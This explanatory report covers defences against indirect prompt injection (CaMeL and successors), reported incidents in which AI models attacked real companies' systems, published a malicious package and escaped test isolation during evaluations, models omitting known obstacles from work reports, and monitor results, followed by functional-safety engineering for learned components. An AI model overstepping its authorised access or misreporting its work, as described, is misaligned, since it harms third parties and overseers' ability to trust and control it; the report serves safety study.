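Peters-Gill and colleagues sort defences against indirect prompt injection by where they act. One group trains the model to give less authority to external text, and another filters or marks that text before the model receives it. Both depend on learned behaviour, so neither gives a firm guarantee. A third group controls the flow of information outside the model. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025.

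CaMeL uses two language models. The privileged model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and it writes a program. If the clerk asks the office agent to book the slot that a haulier has requested by email, the program might have three steps:

1. fetch the haulier's latest email
2. have the quarantined model extract the requested time
3. book a dock for that time

The quarantined model reads the email but has no tools. A planted instruction to send the gate code elsewhere might corrupt the extracted time, but it can't add a fourth step, because the program already exists and its author never receives the email. This property is called control-flow integrity. The software that runs the program also records where each value came from. Before every tool call, it can check a policy, such as one that allows gate codes to go only to known customers.

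Peters-Gill and colleagues extended the method to groups of agents in which one gives work to others. Their version, multi-CaMeL, keeps instructions and outside data in separate channels whenever one agent calls another. They tested each of five models on 949 cases with a planted instruction. The figures are the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
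|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 12.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks with no attacker, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures occurred because the program was fixed before anyone knew what the data contained. For example, if the haulier's email asks for "the same time as last week", the agent needs to look up last week's booking, but it can't if the program doesn't include that step.

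In this experiment, CaMeL had a substantial downside and no benefit for GPT-5.5, but that would be a poor reason to leave it out. Although none of the 949 attacks succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.4%. At that rate, an attacker who sent 1,000 independent emails would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Peters-Gill and colleagues also cite a large public competition in which attackers had some success against every leading model. CaMeL's structural guarantee doesn't weaken with repeated attempts, as long as the software enforces it correctly.

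But they ran CaMeL without any policies, so their figures don't reflect the protection policies give or its drawbacks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), by Garby, Gordon and Sands, reports reruns with and without policies. With policy checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, every attack failed but the agent became far less useful. A newer design in the same comparison, RANDORI, achieved nearly perfect security while remaining as useful as an unprotected agent. All such designs still have trouble when the user tells an agent to do whatever a document says, because they rely on separating instructions from data, and here the data is the instruction.

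CaMeL's policies apply to individual tool calls, so they can't easily express a requirement about a whole task, such as that every booking must eventually lead to a confirmation. *CaMeLoT* (2026), another successor to CaMeL, adds temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or eventually happen. The aim is to check such requirements before the program runs.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted the method to agents that operate a computer through its screen. These agents normally look at the screen before every action, which the separation forbids, so the privileged model has to write a plan that covers everything that might appear. The average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for agents with ordinary tools, and roughly half of each plan was fallbacks that were not used in a given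 run. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without the separation.

The separation also gives less protection when an agent works through a screen. It fixes which actions are possible, but false information on a web page can still affect which branch of the plan the agent follows. A policy can't easily fill this gap. A rule can refer to an action such as "send email", but the same click may log in on one page and delete a file on another. Foerster and colleagues added cross-checks between sources of information about the screen, which make errors less likely but can't rule them out.

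CaMeL mostly passes the swap test among language models, since Peters-Gill and colleagues changed the model and kept the same protocol. The agent's usefulness under CaMeL varied with the model, so engineers who change the model would have to measure it again.

### Is safety a property of the model?

In the March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most safety questions can't be answered without specifying where and how a model will be used. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a message to trick people into opening a harmful link. The message can be an ordinary email about an urgent deadline. The harm is in the linked page, which the criminal doesn't have to show the model. A model could refuse every possible phishing email only by refusing to write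 emails at all.

The same argument applies whenever the model lacks the information that separates a harmful request from a harmless one. More training can't supply that information, so a model trained to refuse more criminals will also refuse more legitimate requests. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse, such as email scanners and lists of harmful web addresses, belong where attackers use the output. They also expect misuse to be easier to detect afterwards, from the hundreds of requests an account may have made, than by judging each request as it arrives.

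Their claim is narrower than the title. It is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection. They accept that a model should refuse to produce some content, such as sexual images of children, in any context, and they don't say that training or testing models is useless.

In *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (May 2024), Cullen O'Keefe replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. Few people would disagree, but he doesn't specify which measures belong where.

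A stronger reply is that training can give a model broad dispositions such as honesty. Engineers design the software around a model for the uses they foresee, but the same model also serves many uses that nobody foresaw. Suppose the office agent fails to book the dock but tells the clerk that it is reserved. The false report breaks no permission, and a filter for harmful text would not block it. The office could add a check that compares reports with the booking system, but customers using the model for legal research or software would need different checks. Training the model to report failures covers all these uses, though imperfectly.

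Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from missing context also has less force here. The model's input includes the booking tool's error, which shows that the booking failed, whereas whether an email is part of a fraud depends on facts outside the input. As a rough guide, a model can learn to act on the relevant information it receives, and other software has to deal with the rest.

Training can make a model tend to behave safely, but it cannot guarantee safe behavior. The assurance specialists Bloomfield and Rushby argue against relying on alignment for a similar reason. Software wrappers protect only the products that have them, so someone also has to be responsible for the model itself. Some laws now give the model's developer separate duties.

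### When isolation and conduct both failed

In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test gave the model a fictional target and a secret to find. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but an outside partner's configuration error had left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, Anthropic had switched off its safeguards against hacking.

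Anthropic first disclosed the incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). At the time, it considered them closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models, but it partly withdrew that judgement in its September assessment. Mythos 5 had published a malicious package in the main public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described its environment as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer evidence, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

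The other models behaved differently in similar conditions. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. It went ahead much less often in reruns that included hints that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped as soon as it concluded that the systems were real, although reruns suggest this was partly luck.

Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked. That is a strong case for the system-level measure, but the models' conduct also mattered, because a model that stopped at the first good evidence would have prevented most of the harm. To compare models in the same surroundings, Anthropic built a simulated version of the test and ran it 150 times for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos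 5.1, 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the test software was designed to provoke harmful actions. Rankings also vary with the test. In another test, which counted attempts to leave an isolated environment, the older Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, 70%, and Mythos 5.1 made no attempts.

Anthropic also ran its production safeguards on records of the first three incidents. The classifiers against hacking would have blocked all three, but they were off because they flag so much legitimate work that cybersecurity tests would be impossible. The auto-mode classifier would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's. It would have denied only 7% of the internal model's actions, because that record looked much like a normal exercise. Another monitor, which reviews records afterwards, flagged about 1% of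 Mythos 5's actions when it was given the model's written reasoning and about 50% when it wasn't. Engineers who add such a monitor should therefore test whether it works better without the reasoning.

Isolation would not have solved the problem in every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately given it access. There was no configuration error to correct. OpenAI had also disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, so isolation can fail even when engineers intend it.

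In October 2026, Anthropic reported more unintended actions on real websites, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension required no retraining and covers every model the company tests, including future ones. But it can't be a general remedy, because many customers use agents for work on the internet. It also makes the tests less like that work, so Anthropic may learn less from them about how a model behaves online.

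### A product fix for a fault in the model

In November 2026, OpenAI used a different kind of measure, addressing a problem in its new models without changing their weights. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), drawing on the company's safety documentation, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left out known obstacles when they reported on their work. For example, a model might hand over a finished-looking analysis without mentioning that a file was missing. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the company added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduced the omissions.

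A few lines of text in a product improved honesty, the main example of a disposition that supposedly has to be trained in. The fix was quick and did not change the model's behaviour in other products. It still relied on training, because the instructions work only if the model has learned to follow them. The control is mixed by the swap test, because engineers could give the same text to another language model but would have to measure its effect again, and it would have no effect on a rule-based program.

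The software that runs the tools could catch some omissions more reliably. It already records every failed call, so it could attach a list of failures to each report, whatever the model writes. That would catch the missing file but not an obstacle that exists only in the model's reasoning, such as a doubt about whether the right data had been used. Neither measure applies to products outside Codex. If the freight yard's office built its agent on the same model, it would have to write its own instructions and check whether they worked.

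## The argument for controls made for each technique

OpenAI reduced its models' omissions in Codex without touching their weights, and the yard vehicle's laser scanner can stop for a person whom the neural network has missed. If such measures were always enough, engineers would not need to know how a component works. The argument that they do need to know has four steps:

1. Causes of failure differ from one technique to another.
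2. Engineers often cannot remove or detect a failure without access to its cause.
3. Some tasks have no outside check as good as the component that performs them.
4. Some necessary controls therefore have to be technique-specific.

The conclusion is modest, since a designer can accept it and still rely mainly on the scanner.

### Where the parameters come from

Clause 8.1.2 of TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, divides an AI component into a model and its parameters. The model is the procedure, such as multiplying inputs by a weight matrix, and the parameters are the numbers it uses. Most of the component's task-specific information is in the parameters. Engineers can review parameters they set by hand, but the learned weights of a neural network are often too complex for anyone to verify. Some learned parameters fall between these cases, because people can analyse and verify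 them after training. Engineers may even extract a relationship from such parameters, confirm it, and use it as engineering knowledge in a new component.

In the yard vehicle, engineers chose the planner's stopping distance. They may have estimated the filter's measurement noise from recordings, but it is a single number that they can confirm with a second recording. Nobody can review the detector's weights as design choices or confirm each one with another recording.

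Whether people can check the parameters also depends on the component's size, and large decision trees are hard to check. Many failures have causes unrelated to the technique. TR 5469 gives the example of a component that uses a distance sensor to judge how close an operator may safely stand to a machine. If someone increases the machine's speed, the old distance is no longer safe, whether the component uses a hand-written rule, a decision tree or a neural network.

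The repairs would still differ. An engineer could find and change the distance in the rule, but a network would need new labelled data and retraining. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, point out that engineers must revalidate the whole system after retraining, because they cannot trace its effects in detail. A detector for unfamiliar input would not help, since the sensor readings look the same as before. So techniques share many causes of failure, but they differ in how engineers can notice and correct the result.

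### Detecting a failure and removing it

The laser scanner seems to be a counterexample to the second step, because it brakes for a person without using information about why the network missed them. Morikawa and Matsubara call a separate safety monitor one of the most popular measures in functional safety. If the monitor is independent enough, they would treat the learned component as not safety-related and apply the strict requirements to the monitor instead.

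But a monitor intercepts failures without making them rarer. Suppose someone is in the vehicle's path 200 times a day, the network misses one person in 1,000, and the scanner fails one time in 10,000 when it has to act. If these failures are independent, the scanner has to act about once every five days, and the vehicle hits someone about once every 137 years. A fleet of 100 such vehicles would hit someone about every 16 months. Halving the network's misses would halve the number of accidents, but to do that, engineers have to find out which people the network misses and why.

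The available tools give limited help. Morikawa and Matsubara rated four explanation methods against the activities that functional safety standards expect, such as specifying requirements and reviewing a component's internals, and found that none fully covered any activity. LIME, which explains one output at a time, could partly support the review, but there are far too many possible situations to explain each one. CORELS, which learns a list of readable rules, could partly support three activities.

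Annex A of TR 5469 provides a broader test of the second step. It assesses how far each software method in IEC 61508-3, the software part of the basic functional safety standard, applies to AI. ISO and IEC wrote the annex for AI elements that can meet existing standards, so its assessments are probably too favourable for a large neural network. Many rows distinguish general-purpose software, such as a library for matrix arithmetic, from the trained model.

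| Method | Does it apply to AI? |
|---|---|
| Black-box testing, which compares outputs with requirements | yes |
| Interface testing | yes |
| Probabilistic testing | yes, with a target probability and a systematically specified test set |
| Fault detection | with a new reading: look for shifts in the input data, new kinds of object and changed rules |
| Graceful degradation | with a new reading: reduce the function when an output becomes less certain |
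| Limits on module size | with a new reading: count nodes, connections or layers instead of lines of code |
| Coding standards | to the libraries, but only with great difficulty to the model |
| Formal proof | to portions of the code, but hardly to the whole application |
| Stateless design | no |

Most rows in the annex carry over unchanged, which counts against the second step. But the methods that carry over easily tend to treat the component as a closed box, while many of the difficult ones require looking inside it. Engineers can therefore use familiar methods to find out that a component fails, but often not why.

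Even the methods that carry over can be demanding. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than one person in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 independent, representative cases with no misses. They also need a requirement to test against, and ISO and IEC ask how anyone could define every case covered by "detect all pedestrians", which includes people in wheelchairs. Some sensor standards avoid this problem by defining detection through measurements, such as a certain number of pixels returning a value within a stated tolerance. That definition works for any technique, but it suits a distance sensor better than a network that labels photographs.

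The annex lists stateless design, in which a program keeps nothing in memory from one input to the next, as "not appropriate" for AI elements, but gives no reason. The yard vehicle's detector is already stateless, while its Kalman filter has to remember earlier measurements to work. A single answer for all AI is too coarse here, which is a small point in favour of treating techniques separately.

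### Tasks without a good outside check

Some of the best support for the third step comes from critics of technique-specific controls. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) want engineers to treat AI components as untrusted black boxes and check them from outside. But they accept that perception is difficult without AI, so the guard may have to use AI too. Their earlier paper, *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), explains that a vehicle needs an accurate model of its surroundings to calculate what to do, and that a learned perception system builds that model. If the yard vehicle's network misses a person, a program that checks the planner's path against the tracks will find no collision.

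Other tasks are easier to check than to perform. For example, finding a good train timetable is hard, but a short program can confirm that no two trains occupy the same section of track at once. Bloomfield and Rushby note that ordinary software can check some solutions that only AI can produce. The third step is true only of some tasks, but that is enough for the argument.

A more serious objection is that an outside check can be much less accurate than the component and still prevent harm. The scanner stops for pallets as well as people, so it makes more mistakes than the network, but most of them cause delays instead of injuries. Designers can often trade accuracy for caution when the system has a safe state.

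Restricting a system to make it safer can also make it less useful. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) gives the example of a robot that works beside people. Limiting its speed at all times reduces both the risk and the robot's output, whereas a protective function could slow it only when somebody is near. Similarly, a mobile robot that steers around people can do more work than one that stops for them. But to steer around people safely, the robot must perceive them and predict where they will go, and engineers can hardly foresee every situation in which it will have to do this.

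Suppose the yard's operator wants the vehicle to drive on when a worker waves it through. A cautious check that ignored every wave would remove this function. A distance sensor cannot tell whether a gesture meant "go" or "stop". The operator therefore needs evidence about the component that reads the gesture, or a second component that can read it independently.

Designers use AI components to back each other up. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024) describes a car in which one AI component lists the objects in camera images and another lists those in data from lidar, which measures distances with laser light. A monitor checks this perception system against a safety requirement. If a monitor relies entirely on two such lists, it cannot detect an object missing from both, so its designers need to know when each component fails. That depends on the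 component's technique, training and sensor.

When a task has no good outside check, designers can leave the task out or choose a technique that is easier to verify. Technique-specific controls are therefore necessary only if designers decide to perform the task with a technique whose failures they cannot otherwise contain.

### Choosing a technique that people can check

The choice of technique is itself a control. If a small decision tree performs well enough, engineers can read every path through it and don't need an activation monitor. Replacing the tree removes this control, so it is specific to the technique.

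Supporters of interpretable models argue that people should use a model they can read instead of trying to explain one they cannot. Explanations of a black-box model are approximations, so they may misrepresent how it reached a decision, as Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. Supporters also doubt that readable models lose much accuracy. According to the survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), simple and accurate models exist for many real datasets.

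Much of the recent evidence concerns generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_n(x_n)

Suppose such a model predicts brake failures from a vehicle's load, mileage and age. An engineer plots the curve for load and sees that the predicted risk falls for vehicles pulling the heaviest trailers. This happens because the yard services those vehicles more often. The engineer can correct the curve before anyone uses it to reduce the servicing. A neural network could learn the same mistake from the same records, but the engineer would have no such curve to inspect.

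ISO and IEC warn that explainability sometimes lowers performance, but in one large test the loss was negligible. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compares ways of predicting heart disease from survey answers. An explainable boosting machine, an additive model that learns its curves from many small trees, scored 0.8430, and the best black box, TabICL, scored 0.8440. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences below 0.005 as unimportant. The additive model processed 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL needed about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

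The loss was larger in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), where a black box had an AUROC of 0.917 and an additive model 0.900. This means the additive model puts 10.0% of pairs of cases in the wrong order, about a fifth more than the black box's 8.3%. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 pharmaceutical tasks, in which readable models had a limited loss of accuracy. In *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) tested a newer generation of additive models, and Billa and colleagues regard the results as strong evidence against a general trade-off.

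Black boxes are also improving. Tabular foundation models are networks trained in advance to make predictions from tables of data. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), one of them, TabPFN, averaged 0.854 over 49 classification datasets, compared with 0.828 for XGBoost, an older method that combines many trees. Neither model is readable, so this difference doesn't measure how much performance is lost by choosing a readable model, but older comparisons with XGBoost may understate that loss. Tabular foundation models now rank near the top of TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets, where Seldon came fourth among 109 entries according to *Seldon TFM family* (2026). But a high rank doesn't imply a large advantage on every task. Another of these models, TabICL, beat the additive model on the heart data by only 0.001.

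Additive models are meant to be readable, but many include surfaces for pairs of inputs. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that these surfaces are often too irregular for a practitioner to compare with what is known about the subject. Koike restricted each surface to a simple bell-like shape. On six benchmarks, the restricted models were about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted surfaces.

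Engineers also can't easily know in advance which readable model to use. Billa and colleagues compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. On classification tasks, they found no stable ranking, and a dataset's properties did not reliably predict which method would do best. Engineers may have to try several, and methods designed to produce especially simple models took much longer to train.

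*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* defends the alternative of keeping the accurate black box and explaining it afterwards, which lost little of what the additive model would have shown. But during development, the researchers found that an obvious way of reading LIME's output reversed every explanation, and they added an automatic test to catch the mistake. In a safety application, such an error could convince an engineer that a dangerous input was reassuring.

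All these comparisons use tables, where a column such as age or blood pressure has a meaning that a single pixel lacks. An additive model with a separate curve for every number in a colour image would therefore be unreadable and probably poor at finding people. The yard vehicle's engineers could reasonably prefer rules or a small tree for the planner, but they have no equally simple replacement for the detector. They might instead change the task by giving people in the yard radio tags, but the vehicle would then miss anyone without one.

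### Incomplete lists and missing thresholds

Engineers who keep the neural network can list its known weaknesses and choose a control for each, but they can't show that the list is complete. Annex B of TR 5469 gives two examples of networks that process camera images, one in a car and one in a warehouse robot, and lists the properties to examine in each. Both lists include robustness and changes in the input data. The car's list adds generalisation, diversity and confidence, while the robot's adds verifiability and transparency. ISO and IEC allow developers to choose properties case by case, so the difference may be justified, but reviewers have no rule for deciding whether either list has left something out.

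Unfamiliar surroundings make the problem worse. Adler and Klaes mention open work yards, where robots may encounter cyclists and other moving objects. If the engineers did not anticipate a certain kind of object, the robot can behave exactly as specified and still be unsafe.

Even for a known weakness, engineers seldom know how much of a control is enough. In ordinary programs, testers can require tests that execute every branch of the code. Neural networks typically have no such branches, so a single image may run almost all the code. Researchers therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates beyond a chosen level. Two tests, x = 1 and x = −1, achieve 100% coverage of the two-neuron network used earlier to explain formal verification, but they leave every value in between untested. A detector could likewise reach high coverage without any test image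 of a person carrying a ladder. There is no agreed coverage percentage at which a network counts as safe enough.

Functional safety standards deal with a similar problem in ordinary software by assigning each safety function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4 and providing tables of suitable measures for each level. Adler and Klaes considered adding such tables for each kind of AI and found two obstacles. One is that the standards do not measure how effective the existing software methods are. Their target failure probabilities apply to random hardware faults, while they treat every software fault as systematic, meaning that it comes from a mistake in design or development, so nobody can show that a new set of AI methods is as effective as the old set. This is a weakness of the standards as much as of AI, although engineers have decades of experience with the older methods.

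The other obstacle is that learned classifiers fail much more often than a safety function should. A safety function at level 4 should fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands. Adler and Klaes put typical error rates for learned classifiers between one in ten and one in 1,000, which is 10 to 10,000 times worse. The comparison is rough, because some classification errors are harmless and the yard vehicle gets several images of each person. But those images look alike, so a network that misses someone in one image may well miss them in the next.

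The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) states that there are no generally agreed norms of good safety practice for AI and calls for alternative safety arguments to fill the gap. ISO and IEC accordingly treat any threshold for a metric as part of an overall acceptance argument, which must be consistent with technology-independent criteria for acceptable risk.

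## The argument for safety measures at the level of the whole system

A criterion for acceptable risk applies to a whole machine in its surroundings, such as the yard vehicle among people on foot. Engineers cannot tell from the error rate of one component whether the machine meets that criterion. They have three further reasons to concentrate on the whole system: testing has limits, open surroundings carry risks, and techniques change quickly. These four reasons are independent of one another.

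### Harm arises in the system

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system whose networks appear in the verification competition, signals when an unmanned aircraft should turn away from another aircraft, the intruder. Its designers stored the advice in a table of over 2 GB, too large for older aircraft computers. Researchers then trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 MB. Once a second, one of these networks scores five options: a weak or strong turn to either side, and "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed.

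Researchers first verified the networks one piece of advice at a time. *Reluplex* (2017), which describes an early verification tool, covers ten properties. One is that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" in certain situations with the intruder directly ahead, and this held for all 42 networks tested. Another is that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. This failed for 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers later considered the behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. A third property failed on the only network it covered, which the researchers planned to retrain. Five checks ran out of time.

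None of these properties rules out a collision, because whether one happens depends on a sequence of events in which the aircraft turns, the positions change and a network gives new advice a second later. Bak and Tran (2022) analysed this closed loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They assumed, in the system's favour, that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows advice immediately, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. They defined a near mid-air collision as the two aircraft coming within 500 feet (about 150 m) of each other horizontally at the same altitude.

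The researchers worked backwards from the collisions. They divided all collision states into about 1.27 million small regions and calculated, for each region, where the aircraft could have been one second earlier if the networks had given the advice that led there. They repeated this step until no earlier position remained or they reached a starting point outside the system's range of about 18.5 km. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the inputs before passing them to the networks. Whenever the rounded system failed, they replayed the encounter with the original networks.

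This usually produced a real failure in less than a minute. In one encounter, a network advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. In another, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path, and the advice turns it back. In a third, the advice switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder passes from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles are the same direction, but the network receives them as numbers at opposite ends of a scale.

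Bak and Tran could prove safety only for the rounded system, and only for some speeds. The networks are meant for aircraft flying at 100 to 1,200 feet per second. One proof covers speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, roughly the speed of sound. Another covers a single pair of speeds, 200 feet per second for the aircraft and 185 for the intruder. When the aircraft used the original networks, they found a collision at 964 feet per second. Random simulation would probably have missed it. In 150 million simulated encounters between aircraft at changing relative altitudes, they found only about seven collisions, none with the aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second.

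The result applies to an early prototype. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), the standardised ACAS Xu uses the large table, and the networks are an alternative design. The study therefore does not show that any fielded system is unsafe. It also gives no probability of collision in real traffic, because the method searches for any failure, however rare, and no system can always avoid a faster intruder that manoeuvres badly.

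A fatal road accident also shows that detecting an object may not prevent harm. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a woman pushing a bicycle, although its radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that the sensors' classifications kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and other, the software that combined them switched from one sensor to another, and the tracker never established where she was going.

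A defender of technique-specific controls can accept all this and still object that preventing harm in the system may require repairing a component. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range at which the networks give advice, which would probably require retraining them. Researchers can also work out from the aircraft's motion what each network must do, and then verify the network alone. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) mentions earlier work of this kind. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) applies a related idea to advice about climbing and descending. Earlier researchers had proved that such advice was safe in some special cases and unsafe in others. The newer method can verify safety over unlimited time without analysing the aircraft's motion together with the network.

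The objection is correct about repairs, but engineers still have to derive the component's requirements from the system, or they may verify the wrong ones. Here, 35 networks violated a rule that did not matter, and 42 satisfied one that was not enough to prevent collisions. The argument therefore supports analysing hazards in the whole system first, but it does not establish that measures outside the component will be sufficient.

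### Testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Suppose a component fails with probability p in each test, independently of the other tests. It then passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, engineers need enough tests that a component with a rate of p would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

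The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, it gives the 30,000 cases mentioned earlier. For one failure in a billion hours, it gives 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would reduce this to about 340 years. If one failure occurs during the tests, the requirement rises from about 3/p to about 4.7/p.

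Civil aviation requires failure rates this low. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers must expect no catastrophic failure during the entire life of all aircraft of one type. Those aircraft can make a billion flights averaging 90 minutes, so the limit is about one failure in a billion hours.

The formula also gives too low a miss rate when tests resemble one another. Suppose 30,000 test images show only 300 people, with 100 nearly identical images of each. If the network either finds a person in all 100 images or misses them in all 100, the engineers have only 300 independent tests, which can't support a miss rate below 1 in 100. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic, and they offer bounds that allow for doubt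 about that assumption.

A safety function outside the AI component greatly reduces the reliability that engineers have to demonstrate for the component itself. Suppose the yard's operator accepts one collision in every 10 million encounters between the vehicle and a person. If the network were the only protection, engineers would need 30 million encounters without a miss, which would take 410 years at 200 encounters a day. If a laser scanner also protects people and fails in only 1 in 10,000 of the cases that the network misses, the network may miss 1 person in 1,000. Engineers can demonstrate that with 3,000 encounters without a miss, which would take 15 days.

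Engineers also have to demonstrate the scanner's failure rate, which takes 30,000 tests. A test rig can run those quickly, and the engineers can add evidence from the scanner's design, which is simple enough to understand. If they establish each rate with 95% confidence, they can be at least 90% confident that both are correct.

This calculation works only if the scanner's rate also holds for the people whom the network misses, and it may not. For example, someone lying on the ground might be hard to recognise in an image and also be below the scanner's beam. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to validate that failures are independent at such low rates. Engineers could test the network and scanner together without assuming anything about how their failures are related, but they would again need 30 million encounters.

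Nobody certifies aircraft by testing alone, so it may seem unfair to demand billions of hours of testing for AI. Engineers also examine the design, which can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, analysis makes engineers 95% confident that a system has no faults. If it then runs for n hours without failing, they can expect about another 10n hours without failure. A new aircraft type might fly only 100,000 hours in its first year, so 10,000 hours of failure-free testing would be enough to begin with. The first year's experience would then support the second year's flights.

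But the initial 95% comes from understanding how the software works, and engineers do not understand a large network's weights in that way. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion about self-driving cars. For extremely low failure rates, the other evidence would have to justify very strong prior beliefs. The method is more useful for moderate requirements, such as the 1 in 1,000 that the yard vehicle's network must meet when the scanner can catch its misses.

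Learning from failures in use may not close the gap either. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an example from the safety engineer Philip Koopman, in which two systems each fail once in a million demands. One has 100 faults that each cause a failure once in 100 million demands, and the other has 100,000 faults that each cause a failure once in 100 billion demands. After a billion demands, engineers will have seen practically every fault in the first system but only about 1% of those in the second. If they repair every fault they have seen, the first system will almost stop failing, while the second will still fail 99% as often as before.

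### Much of the risk comes from open surroundings

In San Francisco in 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a self-driving Cruise taxi, which ran over her and dragged her. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included such an event. A programmer writing rules by hand could easily have overlooked it too.

Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) develop this point for automated driving in *What's Really Different with AI?*. They work at a German university and at companies including Mercedes-Benz and MAN. They argue that current research and standards separate "AI" problems from other problems too sharply. Developers can't foresee everything a vehicle will encounter on public roads, and this uncertainty would remain even if they replaced every learned component with conventional software.

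In their hypothetical case study, a vehicle is passing a row of parked cars when a pedestrian hidden between two of them is about to step into the road. The vehicle's specification omits the fact that parked cars can hide people, so the vehicle drives too fast to stop in time. This fault is in the description of the surroundings and the required behaviour, and engineers can find it before choosing a technique. To correct it, they require the vehicle to track hidden areas and respond to people who might be there. If they then decide to use machine learning, they add a requirement that the training data include labelled hidden areas.

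The row of docks in the freight yard poses the same problem. The earlier speed limit of 4.18 m/s was based on the possibility of somebody stepping out 5 m ahead. That limit would be the same for any program processing the camera images, because the camera can't see through a trailer.

Operators can also make the surroundings less open. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an automated shuttle bus on its own isolated track, which doesn't need the sophisticated perception it would need among other traffic. This measure passes the swap test, but the bus can no longer go everywhere passengers might want. Similarly, a freight yard could fence off one lane for the vehicle, but people would still have to work at the docks.

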